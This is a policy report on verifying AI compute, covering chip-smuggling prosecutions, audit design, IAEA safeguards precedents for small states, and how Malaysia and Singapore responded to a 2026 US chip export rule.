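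The maker's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock that August and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the staff saw non-working replicas, that the real servers had already left, and that the group relabelled replicas before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

These are allegations, though one defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says the defendants deceived it.

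If the allegations are right, the auditors' careful count did not show whether the servers were real. Reading labels would not have exposed the replicas, however many servers the auditors checked. If all 2,107 servers had been replicas, requesting a signed reply from any one of them would have exposed the scheme. If only a tenth had been replicas, testing 29 servers at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one.

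However, the servers were boxed in a warehouse, and a chip cannot sign anything while it is switched off. The auditor would have had to choose a few servers, have them unpacked and start them up. AI servers need a heavier electrical supply than an ordinary wall socket provides, so an auditor who expects to find boxed servers has to arrange the power beforehand. If the servers cannot be started, the report should list them as counted but untested.

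Better equipment would not have prevented all the alleged interference with audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the maker's compliance team also put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Prosecutors say two of the defendants worked to lift the holds, and that one of them helped control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

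A satellite image might have exposed the leases. The Daily Signal reported that the defendants in another case tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 11,000 servers, which would draw roughly 90 MW if each held eight H100s. Newer servers cost more but also draw more, so the actual power draw is probably in the same range. A data centre of that size is easy to see from above, and a lease for one should correspond to a building with enough cooling equipment for that load.

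The 750-server order also shows checks working before delivery, when sellers have the most influence over a customer. The buyers allegedly used the names of Thai companies to hide that the servers were going to China. The purchases appeared to fall through by February 2024, and according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the outcome supports its account.

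*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four federal cases, including Super Micro's, and finds that in each one a front company buys the chips, documents name a false customer, and a broker in South-East Asia sends the goods on. The four cases total about $974 million, though that figure mixes the value of goods with payments received. In the newest case, which the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced in October, prosecutors again allege false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An audit based only on documents would have relied on the papers that prosecutors say were false.

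Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show how often audits succeed, but they are good evidence of what auditors should expect from an adversary with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

### Site visits and directed video

Sending people to every site is expensive, and Avellar would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. Directed video is cheaper. A technician at the site carries a camera while an auditor watches from abroad and chooses which racks to film and which server to open.

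| | Site visit | Directed video |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Travel and several days' work for each team | A few hours for an auditor and a local technician |
| Control over what the auditor sees | High, if the auditor can go anywhere | Limited to what the camera shows |
| Seals and signs of tampering | The auditor can touch and open things | Hard to judge on a screen |
| Main weakness | Few trained people, and advance notice to the operator | Staging and synthetic images |

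An auditor can make a video inspection harder to fake by choosing servers during the call and requesting a signed reply from each one. But the camera could be showing a replica while a real chip elsewhere in the city signs the reply. Timing the replies doesn't locate the chip precisely enough to rule this out, so a treaty verifier would need to visit the site.

The cost of visits matters less for large sites. The Kuala Lumpur site holds about $280 million of equipment, at $227,000 a server. If a visit cost $50,000, four a year would cost less than 0.1% of that. The same visits would be a burden for a university with two servers, so video probably suits small sites better.

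Sending auditors only to sites where the timing check raises an alarm saves money, but an operator that misuses its chips without moving them would never trigger one. Some random visits are worth paying for even when every chip answers on time.

### Who should do the auditing

Avellar names three possible verifiers for exported chips: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS.

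BIS has legal authority over the exporter and can punish violations it finds, but it has too little money and outdated technology. An exporter knows its customers and can refuse the next order, but it also earns more by selling to them. At Super Micro, senior sales staff allegedly worked against their own compliance team. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had set up an in-house export control programme by 2006, when it settled an earlier case over its exports. FDD (2026) argues that the exposure of major Chinese-linked chip smuggling operations shows the limits of industry self-policing. However, the stopped order for 750 servers shows that exporters can screen customers well when they want to.

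An independent auditor has no sales to protect, and firms can hire more auditors faster than an agency can expand its budget. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, another IAPS report, by Aarne and Grunewald, develops this case for an accreditation system in detail. BIS would approve the auditors and could make an audit a condition of exporting. According to Avellar, no such system existed in July 2026.

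Whoever sets up an auditing scheme has to decide what auditors must know, what else they may sell to their clients, and how they can lose their licences. Financial auditing offers a model. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors of listed companies from selling their clients many other services and has required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. A public board inspects the audit firms. Compute auditors would also need engineers who can recognise a tampered server. For a treaty, the accrediting body would probably have to be international, because few governments would accept auditors who answered only to the US government.

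### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Accreditation does little if an auditor depends on the goodwill of the company it audits. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat already required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose the client. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different system, leaving the other 240 as they were. Under the new system:

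1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
3. Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat visits also covered plants still under the old system, so the researchers could check how honestly auditors had reported there. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed.

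Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties. Accurate reports changed behaviour where a regulator could punish violators, so accurate audits of compute may not be enough on their own. In a host state with no such authority, the threat would have to come from elsewhere, such as a chip maker that refuses new orders.

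This is unusually strong evidence, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, which rules out the explanation that it got the more honest ones. But the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat visits together, so the experiment can't show which had the most effect. The experiment also tested ordinary commercial pressure, which is milder than what a government hiding a military project could apply.

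The design could be applied to compute fairly easily. Operators would pay a levy based on the number of chips they declare, and the verifier would use the money to assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee. This would make it much harder to arrange a "friendly" auditor like the one described in the Super Micro indictment. The verifier would also send a different team to repeat some audits. If it repeated one in ten, an auditor who falsified ten reports a year would have a 65% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated.

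Repeat visits are harder for compute than for factory emissions. A factory's emissions today are a reasonable guide to last week's, but a compute operator can bring borrowed servers back between the two visits. The repeat team would have to come within a day or two, or rely on seals that the first team had fitted.

### Ships and their private inspectors

Shipping has used private inspectors in place of state ones for much longer. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country responsible for certifying it as safe. Many of those countries have few surveyors, and the main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, lets them delegate the work. Most rely on classification societies, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register in Britain and DNV in Norway, whose surveyors inspect ships around the world. Liberia, one of the world's poorest countries, has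 one of the largest ship registers, and an American company runs it from Virginia.

A small state can therefore meet a demanding technical duty without building its own inspectorate. The system has Gujarat's old weakness, though, because the shipowner usually chooses and pays the classification society. In December 1999 the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified it as seaworthy. French courts convicted RINA of pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

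Compute audits would need to copy two safeguards from shipping, one of which is commercial pressure. A ship without a valid certificate struggles to get insurance or cargo, so owners want certificates even when their flag state is indifferent. Banks and large cloud customers could similarly ask data centres for audit certificates.

The other safeguard is a second inspection by someone the owner did not choose. Under regional agreements such as the Paris Memorandum, port officials inspect visiting foreign ships, detain dangerous ones, and publish how each flag state and classification society performs. Data centres don't visit foreign ports, so the verifier would have to provide the second inspection through repeat visits. It could also publish each audit firm's error rate so that customers and lenders know whose certificates to trust.

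### Whether access can replace immature technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for verification technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could start tracking chip locations immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up security cameras to show whether any leave. Location reporting built into chips first needs better protection against tampering.

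The argument holds for counting chips as long as inspectors test what they count. The 2,107 servers are an example of what can go wrong when inspectors have access but don't test. Visits and attestation also make up for each other's weaknesses. An auditor's seals make it riskier to extract a chip's key, and attestation can catch a replica because it has no key to sign with.

The number of auditors looks manageable too. Suppose two auditors spent a week on each site four times a year, including travel, and each worked 40 weeks a year. The estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, many of which hold no AI chips, would need about 70 to 265 auditors.

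Auditors' access is a weaker substitute when the verifier wants to know what the chips have been doing. An auditor who visits for two days each quarter doesn't see what happens on the other 89 or so. A permanent presence would be far more expensive, because keeping two people at each site around the clock takes about 11 staff once leave is included, or between 3,700 and 14,600 across the same data centres. These staff would notice chips being removed or cables being moved, but they couldn't tell a training run from customer traffic from the aisle.

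Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power use can reliably identify training when a capable state is hiding it. They think temporary access to the operator's code could make the method workable, because the verifier would learn what measurements to expect from the declared work. But code is among developers' most closely guarded secrets, and an auditor who works for several rivals is an obvious leak risk.

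Their claim assumes strong political will and some participation from the country under inspection, and they expect most of the methods they cover to need years of research. Within those limits, it makes sense to begin audits now with counts, seals and attestation, and add cameras and power meters as operators accept them. Auditors could start with the sites that hold the most chips, because a two-day visit there covers the most compute.

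## How IAEA safeguards work in states with little capacity

The IAEA has audited uranium and plutonium for more than fifty years, often in countries whose governments have almost no nuclear staff. Just over half of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement have so little nuclear material that they qualify for lighter duties. Their experience is the closest precedent for verifying compute in countries that have nobody to do it.

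### The yearly cycle

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all their nuclear material. Safeguards then proceed in six steps.

1. The state sets up a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), a national office that keeps the records and makes operators report what they hold.
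2. The SSAC sends the IAEA an initial report of all nuclear material in the country, with design details for each facility.
3. Operators record every receipt, shipment and loss, and the SSAC passes the changes on.
4. Each facility periodically stops to take stock. IAEA inspectors compare the stock with the records, measure some of it, and check their seals and cameras.
5. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade data and published information.
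6. Once a year the IAEA gives its Board of Governors its conclusions.

The accounting in step 4 comes down to one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power station, where fuel comes in large numbered assemblies, the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, it rarely is, because every measurement has an error. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be up to 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

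The IAEA plans more inspections for the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material fastest. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts estimate how long each possible route would take the state, then sort the routes into those that take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The same method would suit compute. Assuming the usual 40% utilisation, a state with 3,200 H100s would need 90 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a state with 100 would need about eight years.

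Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA's safeguards work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 field verifications, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and checks on over 24,000 seals. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards, or about €50,000 per field verification, including all the analysis.

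The conclusions vary in strength. Nuclear Engineering International reported them for the 190 states under safeguards in 2024.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material did, and the IAEA is still assessing whether there is any undeclared material | 61 |
| Declared material did, but the IAEA lacks the wider powers needed to rule out undeclared material | 31 |
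| The particular material or sites under safeguards stayed in peaceful use (India, Israel, Pakistan and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA therefore reached a conclusion for 175 states. All 15 of the others had the original version of the small quantities protocol.

For 2025, an EU statement to the Board (2026) lists 75 states in the top row and 63 in the second, and repeats that the IAEA can draw no conclusion for states with the original protocol. It doesn't give the total number of states with a conclusion, but 13 states still had the original protocol in mid-2025, so the total was probably near 178 of 191. Iran complicates the count because the IAEA could not reach a conclusion about material at several Iranian nuclear facilities.

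### What the small quantities protocol suspends

A small quantities protocol (SQP) is an addition to a safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's procedures. The IAEA introduced a standard text in 1974 for states with little or no nuclear material. To qualify, a state had to have no nuclear material in a facility and keep any material elsewhere below set limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

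Mayhew and Pirnavskaia's *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* describes a circular flaw in the 1974 text of the small quantities protocol. A state qualified if it had little nuclear material, but the protocol suspended both the initial report and the inspections that would have shown how much it had. The IAEA accepted a state's word unless other information contradicted it. The agency drew attention to the problem in its report for 2003, and in 2005 its Board called the protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter text.

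| | Full agreement | 2005 protocol | 1974 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accounting system | Required | Required | Required |
| Initial report of all nuclear material | Required | Required | Suspended |
| Routine inspections | Yes | Suspended | Suspended |
| Inspections to check the initial report or settle a doubt | Yes | Yes | Suspended |
| Notice of a new facility | On the decision to build | On the decision to build, which also ends the protocol | 180 days before nuclear material arrives |

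Replacing the old text has been slow because each government has to agree. According to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, the change takes effect only when the IAEA has received and acknowledged a signed paper letter, usually from a head of state or foreign minister. The counts below come from *The Capacity-Building Support Needs of States with Small Quantities Protocols* (Robertson, Hirai and Vidaurre-Henry, 2017), Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, and the IAEA.

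| Date | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 38 | 56 |
| April 2022 | 26 | 70 |
| June 2024 | 18 | 81 |
| June 2025 | 13 | 86 |

For most of this period the IAEA drew conclusions about states it had no right to inspect. A table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that the number of states with comprehensive agreements but no conclusion rose from none in 2023 to 15 in 2024, although the old protocols were becoming rarer. The IAEA had changed its standard, and it now says too much time has passed since 2005 for it to keep drawing conclusions about these states.

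### How Saudi Arabia outgrew its protocol

Saudi Arabia kept the 1974 text of its small quantities protocol, which exempted it from hosting inspections, while it built a reactor. On 6 November 2018, the kingdom announced that it had broken ground on a 100-kilowatt research reactor, which it expected to be ready by the end of 2019 (Carnegie Endowment, 2018).

This was legal because the protocol would remain in operation until Saudi Arabia exceeded the limits on material or put fuel into the reactor (Ahmad, 2024). Under the 2005 text, the protocol would have ended when the government decided to build the reactor.

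The reactor was still not running in September 2024, when the Saudi energy minister told the IAEA that his government had asked in July to rescind the protocol (VOA, 2024). The rescission took effect that year, about six years after the ground-breaking. According to Ahmad, full safeguards require the country to have regulations, an effective SSAC, a first inventory, trained staff, controls on nuclear imports and exports, and arrangements for inspectors.

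Full safeguards still leave a gap at undeclared sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report, describes inspection terms that Saudi Arabia and the United States sent to the IAEA in November 2026. Inspectors could enter any part of a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, but the terms give them no such access to undeclared sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called this "very satisfactory". Grossi is also a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs American support, or at least no American veto.

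The United Arab Emirates also had a protocol before it built four power reactors. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the country has now received the IAEA's strongest conclusion for a fourth year. It also helps to fund and train other states' safeguards offices. Money and a large nuclear programme made this possible, so the UAE is a better model for a rich state with a few big data centres than for a poor one with a single server hall.

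### Offices with one or two people

Most states with a small quantities protocol have no reactor and no plan for one. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2016) is a 97-page document for officials who often also handle radiation safety and security. In a very small country, the entire state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC) may be one such official working on it a few days a year.

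Under the 2005 text, that official must send the initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the protocol takes effect. To write it, the official has to ask hospitals, universities, customs and private firms what they hold. After that the duties are light, mainly reporting changes, answering letters from the IAEA, and giving early notice if anyone plans a nuclear facility.

Even this can take years. In April 2021, the IAEA held an online briefing for ministries in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, with around ten participants. The country's new protocol took effect about four years later, together with an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia recommend adopting both at once, because each requires a small government to learn the same things about its own territory.

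States with little capacity often don't answer the IAEA's letters. At the end of 2021, a quarter of states with an active protocol had not named a contact for safeguards. The IAEA's *Plan of Action to Promote the Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements* lists other obstacles the agency has met since 2001, and most would also arise in a scheme to verify AI compute usage.

| Obstacle in nuclear safeguards | Likely equivalent for compute |
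|---|---|
| No assigned contact, or no working SSAC | Nobody to receive an operator's report |
| No legal power to collect information, for instance on imports | No duty on data centres to declare their chips |
| No contact between the nuclear office and mining companies or laboratories | No contact between the responsible ministry and cloud companies or universities |
| Confidentiality laws that conflict with declarations | Privacy laws and contracts that block access to customer records |
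| Low priority and little interest among ministers | The same, unless data centres bring in money |

In the foreword to *Understanding States' Experiences in Safeguards* (Mayhew, Kirsten and colleagues, 2023), Laura Rockwood divides the states that have not acted into the unwilling, the unaware and the unable, and puts only a handful in the unwilling group. The distinction is useful to verifiers because an unanswered letter from a government with one overworked official is weak evidence of cheating.

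Safeguards also take a long time to reach every state. The NPT requires a state to bring its safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of joining, but 38 parties had no agreement in force in May 2005, 18 in 2010 and four in June 2024. Somalia joined the treaty in 1970, and its agreement took effect in 2026.

### Shared inspectors in Europe and South America

Some governments share an inspectorate. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Commission employs its own nuclear inspectors, who can enter facilities in any EU country. Operators send their nuclear material accounts directly to the Commission instead of through a national office. The IAEA does its own checks but shares equipment and software with the Commission.

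The Commission can also punish a company without waiting for the national government. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months, after the company sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. This system lets Malta and Luxembourg do without the engineers they would otherwise need to police a fuel plant.

Argentina and Brazil had both built enrichment plants outside full international safeguards, and each worried about the other. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions.

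ABACC works because Brazil and Argentina each have experts who can inspect the other, so it is a poor model for two states with no experts. Euratom is a better model, though it depends on a treaty whose members have given up an unusual amount of control. A regional compute inspectorate would be cheap compared with national ones. If South-East Asia had 100 sites worth visiting, twenty auditors working in pairs could spend a week at each every quarter.

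### Seals, cameras and data links

Equipment such as seals and cameras reduces the number of inspection visits. The IAEA is replacing an older metal seal, which inspectors had to send back to headquarters, with one they can check on the spot. Cameras cover places where material might move, and in many facilities they send their data to the IAEA automatically. In 2024–25 the IAEA approved routine use of remote transmission at the UAE's reactors.

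In Ukraine, cameras, radiation sensors and electronic seals continued to monitor nuclear sites that inspectors could not always reach because of the war. The IAEA reports that its digital systems worked more than 99.9% of the time. But inspectors had installed the equipment before they lost access, and it depended on people on site not interfering with it.

The safeguards equipment the IAEA has in use cost over €259 million and includes about 55,600 items in 59 states. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing it will cost more than governments have usually contributed. Reviewing camera footage also takes time, though software that picks out relevant images has shortened the work. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised this software at seven Canadian facilities.

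A compute verifier could copy much of the IAEA's approach with cameras at the loading doors and seals on the servers, without anyone in the host government having to understand how either device works.

### Advice and training

The IAEA also tries to strengthen the national offices. A state can request an advisory mission, in which experts review its SSAC and recommend changes. Bolivia and Cameroon received one each in the year to June 2025. In the same period the IAEA held more than 20 training events for 358 people from 147 states, an average of two or three people per state.

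States that need more help can join COMPASS, a programme the IAEA launched in 2020 to help with law, training, equipment and procedures. After a pilot phase that included Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, a regular cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025, these four countries took part in 20 activities, including two reviews of national regulations, two training courses and a practice inspection. Eighteen partners, mostly governments, supported the work. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the cycle was complete.

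It is hard to tell how much COMPASS has achieved. The IAEA's published account for 2025 gives the number of activities and partners, but not the costs or any improvement in the accuracy of states' reports. Saudi Arabia moved to full safeguards soon after its pilot, but it was also finishing a reactor and under international pressure, so training alone does not explain the move.

Capacity is also easy to lose. Robertson and colleagues, who worked at a Japanese training centre, note that only a few people run the SSAC in each of these states, and recommend that training providers coordinate their schedules. If an office has only one official, it closes while that official attends a two-week course abroad. If the official then takes another job, the state has to train a replacement from scratch. Since 1983 the IAEA's nine-month traineeship for young professionals has taken 191 people from 75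 states, an average of two or three per state over four decades.

A compute verification programme could train inspectors faster than the IAEA can, because counting servers and reading attestation results take less study than measuring plutonium. It would have more trouble keeping them, because people who can audit a data centre can usually earn more working for one.

### Iraq and undeclared sites

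Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material just by checking a state's accounts, even good ones. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret weapons programme, part of which had been in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had many capable scientists and a working national office, so a shortage of Iraqi staff does not explain why the IAEA missed the programme.

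The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on nuclear research, uranium mines, the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit places the state has not listed as nuclear, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust, which may contain traces of uranium or plutonium years after the work has stopped.

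By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA can reach its strongest conclusion about a state only if that state has a protocol in force, and even then it can take years. Morocco first received that conclusion for 2024, 13 years after its Additional Protocol took effect.

Compute verification has the same weakness, since a country can declare every registered chip correctly and train a model in another building. An equivalent protocol would let the verifier see electricity accounts and sellers' records, and visit any building that appears in them. Unlike nuclear material, chips leave no dust for an inspector to sample, so if an operator removes the servers before the visit, the inspector may find only an empty room with a large power supply.

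### What carries over to chips

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. When each chip can be identified individually, the calculation of material unaccounted for has no measurement error. If a site starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and returns 120 faulty ones to the maker, it should end with 10,380. If an inspector finds 10,350, 30 are missing or the paperwork is wrong. An auditor can also check that a chip is genuine by having it sign a random number, whereas inspectors need radiation detectors or a laboratory to tell real nuclear fuel from a dummy.

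The small number of suppliers also helps. When nuclear material crosses a border, the IAEA can match the sender's report with the receiver's. Nvidia's sales records could serve as the sender's report for most chips, even if the receiving state had no office to report its imports. False customers and resale would still make some matches unreliable.

The differences between safeguarding nuclear material and verifying compute use matter more than the similarities. An inspector who finds the seal on a cask of spent fuel intact knows most of what they need to, because fuel that hasn't moved can't have been made into a weapon. But a sealed server can train a prohibited model without moving, so inventory records of compute only establish who could have broken a rule.

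A company generally needs a licence to hold significant amounts of nuclear material, so a national regulator starts with a list of operators. In most countries, by contrast, anyone can buy an AI server without telling the government. AI servers also change hands and customers much faster than nuclear fuel, which spends years in a reactor and then decades in storage. A data centre may replace failed chips every week and gain or lose customers every day.

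Infrequent inspections can also miss a fast violation. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of the most dangerous material within about a month, but it rarely visits most small states. An operator with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. By the time of a yearly check, the run could be long over, with all the chips still in place.

The Additional Protocol lets a company cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and inspectors can usually still confirm that no nuclear material is missing. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to verifying a limit on AI training, because the verifier wants to know what a cloud company's customers are computing, and that is the company's main secret.

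The IAEA's legal right to inspect rests on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, but no such treaty covers AI compute.

### A light protocol for small compute hosts

A compute treaty would probably need its own version of the IAEA's small quantities protocol, because most countries have few or no AI chips and full audits there would waste money. The treaty's drafters could use the IAEA's experience with the protocol to decide which verification requirements to suspend and which to keep.

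The ceiling should be low enough that a state could not reach the treaty's training limit within a year. A careful verifier would assume that a cheating state runs every chip at full 16-bit speed all year, which gives the numbers below.

| Training limit | H100s that would need a full year | Same capacity in B200s | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 14 | 0.5 million |
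| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 140 | 5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 1,400 | 50 million |

For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a qualifying state could have up to about 18 modern eight-chip servers in total. An operator that trained with 8-bit numbers could reach the limit with half as many, so the treaty would have to set a lower ceiling or count shorter numbers differently. Universities and hosting companies in many middle-income countries may already have more servers than this. The protocol would therefore suit fewer states under a strict treaty than under a lenient one.

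The terms could be short.

1. The state names a contact and declares all its AI chips above a small minimum, or declares that it has none. Nothing suspends this duty.
2. The verifier keeps the right to visit, but gives up routine audits, power meters and usage records while the state qualifies.
3. The protocol ends when anyone orders chips that would take the country over the ceiling, or applies for the electricity to run them.
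4. Sellers and data centres also report directly to the international office, as operators in the EU do to the Commission.
5. The protocol expires after five years unless the state renews it on the latest text.

The 1974 text lacked the first two terms, and without them the IAEA could not check who qualified. Saudi Arabia's reactor is the reason for the third term. A data centre is quicker to build than a reactor, and an operator could install 400 servers within weeks of delivery, so notice has to come when the servers are ordered. The fourth term covers the quarter of states that might never name a contact. Expiry would prevent a repeat of what happened with the original text, which 13 governments were still using twenty years after the Board found it inadequate.

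Declarations of zero AI chips would be worth collecting. If a country declares none and a seller's records show 500 going there, the office has a discrepancy to investigate, where otherwise it would have only a record of a sale.

Visits could be infrequent if states could not predict them. If the office chose a quarter of the light-protocol states by lottery each year, a state would have about a 68% chance of at least one visit in four years. The office would also have to add up the capacity of neighbouring states, because ten countries with 320 H100s each could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if the links between them were fast enough.

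This protocol would not stop a determined government or smuggler, because a cluster of 320 H100s is far too small for satellites to find. A search for hidden clusters would require the treaty to include an equivalent of the nuclear Additional Protocol, which the EU treats as part of the normal standard even for states with little nuclear material.

### Who would do the inspecting

A treaty also has to specify whose inspectors make the visits. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) compared 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 in *Who Watches?*, which came out of a short research sprint at Uppsala University. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. Agreements with more members varied more in who did the inspecting.

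| Who inspects | Share of mechanisms in multilateral agreements |
|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 53% |
| A body the treaty creates | 26% |
| An existing outside body | 21% |

International bodies ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms but conducted 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which are prompted by a suspicion. They tended to have access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors more often examined particular items in depth.

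Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with agreements between two countries in which governments oversee AI laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. This order suits the United States and China, which both have engineers to send. It does little for a host state that has no inspectors to send and would only receive the other side's.

The numbers show what agreements provide for, not how well the inspections worked, and 13 challenge mechanisms are too few to support a firm rule. Many of the agreements between two countries also date from the Cold War, when both sides were large military powers that wanted to count each other's missiles, so the pattern may reflect who was negotiating more than which kind of inspector does the job better.

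For small host countries, an international or regional body still looks like the better choice. Its inspectors could cover many countries, and a government that distrusts Washington or Beijing might admit them more readily. It could begin as a small office that collects declarations and sends accredited auditors, then hire its own inspectors as the number of large sites grows. The IAEA also started small, and operated for more than a decade before the NPT extended its inspections to whole countries.

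## Sovereignty objections and the terms of a host state's consent

Installing seals or power meters in a data centre, or sending in auditors, requires permission. A host government may refuse even when it has nothing to hide, and one without inspectors has an extra reason to refuse because it cannot check what the visitors do. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries and for data centres that serve large Chinese customers. In response, some host governments have said what they object to and what they would accept.

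### How host governments answered the November rule

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was already considering controls before Washington announced the rule. On 12 November he said a new law might make companies planning data centres disclose each site's operator, location and number of AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the cloud company Megaspeed. He said that if it had bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law to use.

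On 18 November Johari was still asking Washington how the rule treats data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements. By 1 December he was telling parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who imports the chips, and that he had asked Washington for their names. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that officials could use the list to track shipments in a public registry. Malaysia could offer to use its legal powers, which Washington lacks, in exchange for sales records that it lacks and Washington can obtain.

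Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called it fair for Washington to forbid American companies to export to China, and said Malaysia would observe the ban "because that is the agreement you have with your company" (The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026)). A week later he told parliament that Malaysia would let the United States insist that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to America. He would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). But the November rule mainly concerns chips supplied to data centres, so his answer does not settle whether Malaysia would help Washington check who rents them.

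The United States and China both matter to Malaysia's economy. Mustaffa puts American investment at about RM60 billion and Chinese investment at about RM38 billion. On 6 December Anwar said that negotiations were continuing and that a common position among the members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, would strengthen their case (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). Four of the five countries, including Indonesia and Thailand, belong to ASEAN, but Brazil does not and would have to negotiate separately.

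Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but can facilitate American checks and will act against companies that use Singapore to evade the controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Such a check had already taken place in June 2025, when BIS examined goods, documents and end use at Megaspeed, four months after Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation into several companies. A day after the rule appeared, Singapore's digital minister was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

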